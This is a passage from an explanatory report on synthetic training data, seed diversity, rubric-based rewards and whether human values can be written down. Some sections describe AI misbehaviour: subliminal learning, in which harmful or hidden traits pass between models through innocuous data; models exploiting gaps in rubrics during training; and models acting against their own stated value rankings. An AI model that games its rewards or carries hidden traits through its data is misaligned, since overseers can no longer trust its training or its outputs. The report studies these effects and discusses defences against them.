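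In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how many seeds a developer needs. They took seeds from GSM8K, a training set of about 7,400 school mathematics problems written by people, and made seven synthetic sets of roughly equal size. The sets ranged from 7 seeds with 999 rewrites of each to about 740 seeds with 9 rewrites of each. GPT-4.1 wrote the new problems and GPT-5.2 solved them.

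To compare the sets, the researchers turned every text into a point in space, so that similar texts lie close together. They measured each set against a reference set with one rewrite of every GSM8K training problem, and calculated two scores:

fidelity = e^(−N/κ)

diversity = e^(−(T − N)/κ)

N is the average distance from a generated problem to the nearest problem in the reference set. T is the average distance when the generated problems are spread evenly across the whole reference set, matched so that this average is as small as possible. The constant κ is the typical distance between two reference problems. If all the generated problems cluster around a single reference problem, N is small but T is large. Fidelity is then high, because each generated problem is close to a reference problem, but diversity is low.

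The team fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each set. Its accuracy on new problems rose with diversity, with a correlation of 0.97 across the seven sets. Fidelity had no significant relationship with accuracy. Someone reading generated problems one at a time is in effect checking fidelity, and so would have missed the differences in diversity that predicted accuracy.

This counts against using a very small number of seeds. Self-Instruct generated 300 instructions per seed, a ratio between those of the second- and third-smallest seed sets here. But each prompt here contained one seed and asked for a similar problem, which ties the model more closely to the seed than Self-Instruct's list of eight varied tasks does. The best synthetic data used far more than a handful of seeds, since it came from rewriting each of about 7,400 human-written training problems once. It gave better results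 than the original problems, although GPT-5.2's solutions may explain part of that lead.

Seeds can also show a model what a realistic task looks like, and a few seem to be enough to make a difference. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which generates tasks for AI agents that operate ordinary software, compared tasks written with and without seeds for three programs. With seeds, the tasks for the Firefox browser had an investigative journalist or a fundraiser researching grants on real websites. Without them, the tasks became demonstrations of features, such as importing a security certificate. The model presumably already had information about how journalists use a browser, but it used that information only when given examples of the kind of task wanted.

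Poor seeds can make a model worse. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on seed examples from different sources before training it on its own output. Seeds from a smaller, weaker reasoning model made its results significantly worse. Because the seeds came from models, the experiment provides little evidence about careless human writing, but the later rounds of training did start from them in the same way. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) tries to find weak seeds automatically. It scores each seed by how many of the instructions generated from it survive filtering, and replaces low-scoring seeds during training. A high-scoring seed produces varied instructions, but a pharmacist would still have to decide whether those instructions are medically sensible.

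### What the generating model adds

The seeds are a tiny part of the final text, and the generating model's habits shape the rest. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that models' answers were about three times as long as people's and used a less varied vocabulary, scoring 79.6 against 89.2 for people's. The range of meanings differed much less. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a similar problem with model-written requests, which are complete and well organised, while real users write casually and in many different ways. The coding model's developers therefore had a model rewrite the requests in randomly chosen styles.

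The same seeds can also produce quite different data depending on the model that expands them. In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had models of about 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same starting tasks to make them harder. A separate model wrote all the answers, so only the instructions differed. Llama-3.1-8B solved 67.1% of the GSM8K problems after fine-tuning with the small model's instructions and 64.2% with the large model's. The researchers attribute the difference to large models being more certain of the next word and therefore writing less varied text.

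More expansion did not always help. After a third round of rewriting, another model rated nearly 70% of the small model's general instructions "very hard", and models trained on the small model's data got worse at following instructions and at coding. The general starting tasks came from Alpaca, a data set that Stanford researchers had built with a version of Self-Instruct, so by the third round the text was several steps removed from anything a person had written.

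In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes their original experiment, in which a model was told to love owls and then wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers without the instruction, named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies also passed between models through numbers.

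Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could also pass on a model's preference. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences on subjects such as microscopes. One judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a second judge rejected only about 2% of those that remained. A copy trained on 10,000 paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases by a model without the instruction. The effect was 11 points for eagles, two to three for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins instead, the increase was still 18 points, and a reader could have approved every sentence without suspecting that the set would pass on a preference for dolphins.

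It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's existing weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex that addition can be. In their tests with open models, the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving copy mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the test used the same standard opening instruction as the training, but in only 13% without it. The rate before training was 9%.

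These results make subliminal learning look fragile, but LoRA is a common method and developers often keep the same standard instruction throughout. Nief and colleagues also couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it works. The effect has been reliable on that service, and Gisler and colleagues ran their tests there. Both studies used harmless preferences, and the evidence for transfer between different kinds of model is mixed.

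The original Self-Instruct recipe should be fairly safe from this, since the same untuned GPT-3 generated the data and was trained on it, and so had no special trait to pass on. The risk is greater when a developer gives the generating model extra instructions or training that the model trained on its data isn't meant to pick up. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generating model directly for unwanted traits and recording which model generated each piece of data.

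### From seeds to source documents

Developers still generate tasks from seeds, but with more checking than in 2022. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) has the model reason step by step before writing a new task, and discards problems with a definite answer if the model's answers to them differ. This should catch many errors of the kind found in 42% of the answers in the original audit, although a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

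Several groups now start from large collections of real text to get breadth. *FineInstructions* (2026) matched documents with a stock of about 18 million instruction templates and produced roughly 1.08 billion instructions. No single template accounts for more than 0.09% of them. Variety still grows slowly at this scale, as the paper estimates that ten times as many documents bring in only about 1.7 times as many different templates. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) also ties generated questions to real sources, and its data set has the most varied vocabulary of the synthetic sets the paper compares. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a model to rewrite existing texts and remove toxic language. The rewritten texts were slightly more diverse than the originals and far more diverse than conversations the model had made up.

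*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) uses no seed pairs. It starts from unpaired questions and answers, has models write the missing half of each pair, and can drop pairs from which the models can't reconstruct the original.

These methods still depend on human writing, but a developer can collect text that people wrote for other purposes instead of commissioning new text. A hospital with thousands of patients' questions on file would probably get better coverage by rewriting those, with permission and without names, than by writing ten new seeds. Written seeds are more useful when no such archive exists, as with the office tasks in *Gym-Anything*, or when the archive lacks the cases that worry the pharmacist most.

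## The case for rubrics written by experts

A developer who has prompts also needs a way to score the model's answers. In mathematics and coding, a program can compare the final number with the known solution or run the code on test cases. No program can check an answer to the warfarin question this way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends training based on such checks to questions like this one by replacing the single check with a list of criteria. A pharmacist who writes the list can state things that a nurse's pick doesn't show, such as how much each part of an answer matters and which mistakes could hurt the patient.

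### From verdicts to a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge model's verdicts on a prompt's weighted criteria become the reward. The pharmacist's earlier list had only positive weights, but a criterion can also describe a fault, in which case its weight is negative. A list of this kind might look like this:

- The answer states that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in someone who takes warfarin (weight 5).
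- The answer tells the patient to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking any painkiller (weight 3).
- The answer suggests skipping warfarin for a few days so that the patient can take ibuprofen (weight −4).

An answer earns credit for the positive criteria it meets and the faults it avoids:

score = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

All weights count as positive numbers here, so the total is 12. An answer that warns about bleeding and doesn't suggest skipping the warfarin, but never mentions a pharmacist, scores (5 + 4) / 12 = 0.75. An answer that gives both the warning and the referral but suggests skipping the warfarin scores (5 + 3) / 12, or about 0.67. Without the last criterion, the answer with the dangerous suggestion would have scored higher, with 8/8 against 5/8.

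Gunjal and colleagues get the same arithmetic by wording faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". An answer can therefore earn credit without saying anything useful. For example, "I can't help with that" scores 4/12 because it commits no fault. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that subtracts the weight of any faults and divides by the positive weights alone.

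| Answer | Credit for avoided faults | Penalty for committed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding, no referral, no fault | 9/12 | 5/8 |
| Warns and refers, but suggests skipping warfarin | 8/12 | 4/8 |
| Declines to help | 4/12 | 0 |

The order is the same either way. The choice of formula doesn't even affect training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm Gunjal and colleagues used. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt and turns each reward r into an advantage:

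advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Changing the scoring formula shifts and stretches all the scores for a prompt together. Calculating the advantage cancels out both changes, unless the developer raises negative scores to zero. The formula still matters when comparing average scores from different studies.

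A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model has a 10% chance of success on a hard prompt and writes eight answers, all eight will fail a pass-or-fail test about 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). A rubric can still score a near miss above a complete failure, so the model can learn from a group in which every answer fails.

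A team at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions as better search queries. Rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups when the reward was pass-or-fail, but within 44% when it combined a rubric with graded measures of the search results. Search quality improved by up to 6% or 6.7%, depending on the measure. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the rubric. Graded scores are also an advantage over pass-or-fail checks but not over labels, since a reward model trained on labels gives graded scores too.

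### What physicians wrote for HealthBench

The best-known collection of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test models on health questions. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations and, by Gunjal and colleagues' count, about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Tkachenko and colleagues note that building such data sets can require hundreds of physicians.

A model, GPT-4.1, then applies the criteria. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), OpenAI validated this judge on 60,896 examples by comparing its agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third. This supports using a model to apply criteria written by experts, though it doesn't test whether the physicians chose the right criteria.

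HealthBench was designed as a test, and there is less evidence on training with criteria from experts. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run on prompts with complicated instructions, each with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on about 320 prompts, and its score on 81 others rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The judge model cost about $12. But the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten versions of the model, so the reported score probably overstates the gain. Scores on the training prompts also fell in the last two of the five passes through the data.

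### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues ran the most influential training experiment. All seven researchers did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data made by human experts. Yet language models, rather than experts, wrote the rubrics for the main results. GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote them for about 20,000 science prompts.

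The model that wrote each rubric was given the question and a reference answer from an existing data set, which the team treated as a stand-in for expert knowledge. It marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these categories 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

The researchers then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared several ways to set the reward:

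- The judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 with no further guidance.
- The judge gives the same kind of rating after comparing the answer with the reference answer.
- The judge applies one list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", to every prompt.
- The judge applies the prompt's own rubric line by line, and a formula adds up the weights.
- The judge reads the prompt's own rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

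The best rubric method beat the unguided rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points. The project's web page, Scale Labs' *Rubrics as Rewards*, gives an older figure of 28% for HealthBench. The lead over ratings that used a reference answer was small but consistent. GPT-4o-mini judged the HealthBench answers in both training and testing, so part of that gain could come from learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. That explanation is less likely for the gain on multiple-choice questions.

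The general list did worse than the specific rubrics, and Gunjal and colleagues say it missed what individual prompts required. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats principles and rubrics as the same kind of object. It describes a constitution as a prior, meaning the developer's general expectation about what matters before seeing a prompt, and a rubric as that expectation updated for one prompt. The experiment suggests the update is worth making, although its general list, with items like "response is concise", is a poor substitute for a carefully written constitution.

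The best method overall was to have a judge read the rubric and give a single rating, rather than add up weighted scores. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but they point out that weighted sums are easier to interpret. If an answer to the warfarin question scores 8/12, the pharmacist can see which line it lost points on, which she couldn't learn from a rating of 7 out of 10.

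Rubrics helped small judge models most. The researchers took answers that practitioners had approved, made deliberately altered versions, and had judges of different sizes rate both. With the rubric, every judge rated the approved answer higher more often, and the smallest judges improved most. A small judge may lack the information that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but it can check whether an answer says so. Rubrics also helped small judges most in training. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score was 0.047 higher with rubrics than with unguided ratings. Across all the judges, the trained models' scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and from 0.220 to 0.254 without.

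### Physicians and models as authors

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by models. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria as the standard.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Unguided ratings | 23.9% |
| Ratings with a reference answer | 31.7% |
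| Model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics with reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics scored slightly lower, even though they came from the same benchmark as the test, which should have helped them. The difference is too small to mean much, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers scored 35.9% here but 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments with a seemingly similar set-up.

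Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because rubrics written without reference answers did worse. If an expert has to write a good answer to every prompt before a model can write the rubric, the developer still needs the expert, just for a different task. But the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. A company that sells expert data has an interest in finding that experts are crucial but not in finding that models can match physicians, which makes the second finding a little more credible.

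*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap, and it tests judgment directly instead of training a model. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, chosen to be hard, such as pairs in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The table shows how often judge models picked the answer that people preferred.

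| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Stronger models did not write much better rubrics, and neither sampling more rubrics from the same model nor having it revise them closed the gap with human-written ones. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two criteria picked at random from the human list, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own. The gap was widest on safety, where it picked the preferred answer in fewer than 30% of cases with its own rubrics, which is below chance, and in about 90% with human ones. The human rubrics specified when refusing was the right response.

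The examples in *RubricBench* suggest that models tend to take a prompt at face value when they write rubrics. One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate, but the model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% wins. A science prompt in Gunjal and colleagues' data is about how "immulcifiers" (probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The model-written rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining what immulcifiers do, whereas a chemist would presumably have questioned the word.

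Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if no annotator thought of it. The method that recovered the most started from broad criteria written by people.

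The comparison favours people in one respect, because their rubrics were reviewed and the model-written ones were not. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* has the same imbalance, because only the clinicians' rubrics had to pass a validation step. Even so, better reviewing would have to account for a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

The two studies can both be right. In the HealthBench experiment, the model usually had a reference answer, which could reveal a trap in the question. Training also averages over thousands of prompts, most of which may have no trap, while *RubricBench* selects for difficulty. Model-written rubrics may therefore raise an average score and still fail on the cases that worry a pharmacist most. Even with the best human rubrics, judges got about 15% of the pairs wrong, in some cases because they preferred an answer despite noticing that it failed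 an essential criterion.

### Where an expert's time might go

Chen and colleagues sort criteria by source, which can be the wording of the task, the observed behaviour of models, or outside knowledge such as laws and professional standards. The *RubricBench* results suggest that models handle the explicit requirements in a prompt better than unstated ones. An expert's time is therefore probably best spent on outside knowledge and faults that the prompt doesn't hint at.

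Models have difficulty anticipating faults. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written pitfalls from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful pitfalls requires knowing which mistakes are common or dangerous, which often takes human intuition and expertise. They didn't test pitfalls written by physicians, so this is still a guess. Removing the importance categories raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, which casts doubt on how much careful weighting adds. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%.

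A model may learn to exploit gaps in a rubric during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a generated rubric that checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer with another factual error earned full marks. Some developers therefore add criteria during training, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which derives them by comparing the model's current answers with those of a control model.

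Tkachenko and colleagues try to find the gaps in advance. Their method collects answers from a stronger and a weaker model and has a model draft five rubrics. For each criterion, it calculates:

edge = share of the stronger model's answers that pass − share of the weaker model's answers that pass

The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge. It then looks for missing criteria, partly by generating bad answers and having a separate reviewer model identify their flaws. Finally, it deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. In tests against expert rubrics, its ranking of answers matched the experts' ranking 9% better than the best rival automatic method. Training on its rubrics also gave 4.5% better results on HealthBench than training on the strongest rival's.

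These gains are over other automatic methods, and the researchers still call expert rubrics the gold standard. Relying on the edge can also remove good criteria. Suppose stronger models write more detailed plans and so suggest skipping warfarin more often than weaker ones. A criterion against that suggestion would have a negative edge, so the method could delete it, even though an expert's criteria are most valuable when the best available models make the same mistake.

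Experts could also write rubrics for some prompts and let a model imitate them for the rest. *RubricRAG* (2026) gives a model human-written rubrics for similar questions before the model writes a new one. This brought the wording closer to human rubrics than simple prompting did, although similar wording doesn't prove that a rubric is useful. Another option is to give the model a trustworthy source. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) used medical case reports to check model-written rubrics and dropped 11.6% of the criteria. A senior medical student then reviewed a sample of 130 rubrics.

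### Rubrics worked out from labels

A model can also infer criteria from preference labels. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and have it work out why one was preferred. In one example, the task is to make "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The model produces a hard rule, that the answer must be in the negative form, and principles such as preserving the original meaning.

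Some of these explanations are wrong, so the researchers have the model compare the two answers again using its rubric, and they discard the rubric if the model's pick contradicts the label. They used the remaining rubrics to train two models with 8 billion parameters, one to write rubrics for new prompts and one to judge answers with them. Together, the two models averaged 70.1 across a set of benchmarks for reward models, compared with 61.7 for the best existing model of about the same size. The same model without this training, prompted to write rubrics and judge answers, scored 57.7.

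Much the same group went further with a method called Rubric-ARM. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train the rubric writer and the judge in turns, with a very simple basic reward:

reward = 1 if the judge's pick matches the label, otherwise 0

They first train the judge to use rubrics from a fixed rubric writer, also rewarding it for laying out its reasoning properly. They then fix the judge and train the writer to produce rubrics that lead the judge to the right choice. Training both at once would be unstable because each would be adapting to the other as it changed. The researchers report an average gain of 4.7% on reward-model benchmarks, and assistants trained with the resulting judgments also improved.

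Both methods still depend on labels, since a rubric counts as good only if it reproduces them. A rubric can be rewarded even if its criteria aren't the real reasons for a preference. If labellers tend to favour long answers, the criterion "The answer is thorough and detailed" will predict many of their picks and could be kept. The advantage over an ordinary reward model is that a person can read that criterion and delete it.

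Some of the labels in *OpenRubrics* also come from models. For the medical and science prompts, several models wrote answers and two reward models ranked them, so a physician who reads one of the medical rubrics is reading an explanation of what reward models prefer. It is also hard to discover what all the answers lack by comparing them. If both answers to the warfarin question leave out the signs of bleeding, comparing them won't show that the signs belong there. A pharmacist can add that criterion from her own knowledge.

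In Vanguard's project, experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explained each grade. Bansal and colleagues turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the new query preserves what the user wanted to know. They compared the judge model's scores with the experts' grades before training on about 79,000 questions. This check used the same sample that had produced the criteria, so it was weaker than a test on new examples. But the explanations made the grades useful at this scale, since 100 grades alone would have been far too few to train a reliable reward model.

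## Whether what people want can be written down

Vanguard's experts could explain why they gave a search query a 0 or a 2, and a team could turn their explanations into criteria. Sceptics doubt that people can do this for everything they care about. Their strongest argument has three premises:

1. People recognise good work by standards they cannot fully state.
2. A written input carries only what its author has stated.
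3. A model that applies the text still has to decide the cases it leaves open, and does so from habits it acquired in training.

If all three are true, an assistant trained from a text partly reflects the habits of the model that expanded it. The author can't find where this happened by rereading the text, because the habits were never in it.

The idea that people know more than they can state is much older than language models. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) why nobody can describe the aroma of coffee, and Michael Polanyi later called such knowledge tacit. Similarly, the pharmacist can't describe the right tone for a worried patient, but she can still record her choice as a label.

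A text conveys what its author and reader both already know as well as what it spells out, so the premise about what a text carries is too strong. Constitutional AI used a principle about a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" without defining any of those adjectives, and the principle worked because the judge model had already learned how people use them. This helps the supporters, but the sceptics can still argue more narrowly that a text fails wherever the model understands the words differently from the author, and that claim is harder to dismiss.

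There is some evidence that models keep their habits even when a text is explicit. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values for each model by how often it preferred them. They derived a second ranking from the actions each model chose in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They then put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and ran the dilemmas again. A few models moved closer to their stated ranking, but many moved further away, and Claude models consistently moved further away. However, a bare ranking of 16 words is a poor specification, and rules with reasons have done better in training. The models may also have had no fixed ranking to follow. When they could answer "equal" or "depends", every model did so in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons.

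### Passing a concept from one model to another

To measure how much of a concept words can carry, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, had language models act as both writer and reader. Suppose the concept is whether an answer reassures a patient without being dismissive. Their test would work like this:

1. One model gets a prompt that describes the concept and labels a set of answers yes or no.
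2. A second model sees 30 of the labelled answers, but not the prompt, and writes the prompt that it infers was behind the labels.
3. The first model labels new answers twice, once with the original prompt and once with the reconstructed one.
4. The researchers measure how much the two sets of labels have in common.

They use mutual information, which counts in bits how much one set of labels reveals about the other:

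I(m; m′) = H(m) − H(m | m′)

Here m is an answer's label under the original prompt and m′ is its label under the reconstruction. H(m) is the uncertainty about m, and H(m | m′) is the uncertainty that remains once m′ is known. The difference, H(m) − H(m | m′), is 1 bit if half the answers are labelled yes and the reconstruction reproduces every label. It is 0 if the two sets of labels are unrelated, or if the model labels everything yes under the original prompt, because H(m) is then 0.

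A concept could fail this test merely because someone described it badly, so the researchers first searched for the best wording. They collected short fragments of instruction, built prompts from the ones that helped, and estimated how many useful fragments the search had missed. For this they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet:

missing fragments ≈ f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

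Here f₁ is the number of fragments found exactly once, and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. If the search found 10 fragments once and 8 twice, about 5 are still missing. This estimate is a minimum, and it covers only the kinds of fragment the search could have found, which excludes, for example, a change in the whole prompt's tone.

Spangher and colleagues ran the test with 14 open models of 1.2 to 73 billion parameters and 1,270 concepts from eight domains, including humour, fiction, peer review and patents. For each concept they plotted transmission against the models' general ability and checked whether the curve levelled off. They compared the results with how well the best models transmitted simple rules that a program can check, such as "this text contains at least one question mark".

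| Result | Concepts | Typical content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models already transmit it | 321 | Patterns within a short passage | A joke's set-up and punchline |
| Transmission still improves with ability | 884 | The structure of a whole text, or an explicit standard | Whether a story's invented world is coherent |
| Transmission levels off too low | 65 | Identity and social groups, or facts outside the text | A comedian's distinctive voice |

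Only 5% of the concepts levelled off, but the tested models couldn't yet reliably pass on the 70% in the middle row. The researchers found no ceiling for that 70%, but that doesn't show that stronger models will succeed. The tested models are weaker than the ones leading developers now use, so current models may already transmit some of these concepts. When the team tried GPT-5.6, a far stronger model, all 65 concepts that had levelled off stayed below the yardstick.

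Humour accounts for 41 of the 65 concepts, and none come from mathematics, patents, press releases or public comments on regulations. About 15% concern facts that aren't in the text, such as whether the data and code behind a scientific paper are really available to others. A model couldn't determine this from the text however the concept was worded, so these cases show missing information rather than a limit of language. The team didn't test factual or procedural concepts, which make up most of what a pharmacist would put in a rubric about warfarin. The right tone for a worried patient may be harder to convey than those facts and procedures.

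People can often show what they can't describe, so the researchers expected examples to help where definitions failed. They took 449 concepts, including the 65, and added four texts to each definition, two that the first model had labelled yes and two it had labelled no. On two of the larger models, with 14 and 70 billion parameters, transmission rose by an average of 0.006 bits. On one model 42 concepts improved by more than the measurement noise, and on the other 43 did. Only four concepts improved on both, about as many as chance would produce (42 × 43 / 449). The researchers tried nine other ways of choosing or writing examples, and none beat picking them at random.

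The test itself might have lowered transmission, because the second model had to write a rule, and anything in an example that no rule can express would be lost. The researchers therefore let the second model return labelled examples instead, but transmission fell from 0.036 to 0.022 bits on the smaller of the two models and from 0.043 to 0.030 on the larger. They conclude that the models may not have the knowledge that the examples were supposed to bring out.

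But the model labelled those examples itself. If it mislabels which answers are dismissive, its examples will repeat the mistake, so the result is little evidence about examples chosen by a pharmacist. A smaller experiment avoided this problem by using a question with a known answer: which pieces of humour were by a particular author. The team gave models either six pieces by the author and six by others, or a description of the author's voice in up to 150 words. On the largest models, the examples beat the description by only about 2 percentage points, short of the 5 points the team had set in advance as a meaningful gain.

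People can share a concept that models fail to pass on. The researchers looked for published studies of human agreement on each of the 65 concepts and found one for 37. People agreed moderately or well on 28 of these, or 76%. Most of the studies measure agreement with kappa or a similar statistic, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Agreement was 0.72 when annotators identified the target of a dark-humour meme, but only 0.19 when they judged how original a joke's premise was.

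This supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Annotators in such studies usually receive training and written guidelines, so in at least some cases a text did convey the concept to readers with the right background. The models may have lacked that background, in which case better wording wouldn't have helped them. Some of the studies are also only loosely matched to the concepts. For one concept, the evidence of high agreement is a 1968 comparison between the issues in the news and the issues 100 voters cared about.

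More worryingly, people agree poorly on 53% of the 679 concepts that have human studies and that models already transmit well or are getting better at transmitting. Evidently, one model can pass on a standard to another that people don't share. Spangher and colleagues warn that their measure gives a high score to any rule the second model can restate, even a wrong one. If the first model labels long answers as reassuring and the second infers that rule, the score is high even though neither has learned what reassures a patient.

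### Where principles give no single answer

A concept may be clear and still not settle a case, because another principle pulls the other way. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, borrow the legal term discretion for the freedom to decide which answer is better when the principles don't determine it. They compare two answers at a time and give each principle a value of +1 if it favours the first answer, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

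- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favours each answer.
- Indifference: every principle has the value 0.

In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. One answer mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour, another tells the user to see a doctor, and a third offers cheerful reassurance. Three people who accept the same principles will choose different answers if one puts accuracy first, another puts referral to experts first, and the third puts calming the user first.

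The team applied 21 principles, which an earlier project had collected from the public, to two sets of human safety labels. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs of answers. Where they pointed to one answer, the human labels went against it 28.9% of the time in a data set from Anthropic and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, but the annotators may have been responding to something the 21 principles left out. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles, and the annotators had never seen the list. The data can't separate these explanations, so the figures are upper limits on how careless the annotators were and on how much the principles missed.

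A new principle will settle some cases that the existing ones leave undecided, but it will conflict with them in other cases. Narrower principles conflict less often but leave more cases uncovered.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps on a much larger scale. The team started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests that set two of these values against each other. In one, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The final set had more than 300,000 varied scenarios.

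Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer on both values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when half of the models score 6 and the other half 3. More than 70,000 scenarios showed wide disagreement across most of the models.

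To test whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, the team checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models from different companies read the whole spec and voted on each answer. An answer failed if the majority judged that it violated the spec or couldn't tell. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
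|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column, which shows how often all five answers failed, is better evidence than the rate at which at least one failed. When answers differ widely, at least one is likely to break a rule, but at least one of five very different answers should also satisfy a clear specification. All five failed almost 5 times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as they did in random scenarios. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest, a more than 13-fold increase. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times comes from these two comparisons.

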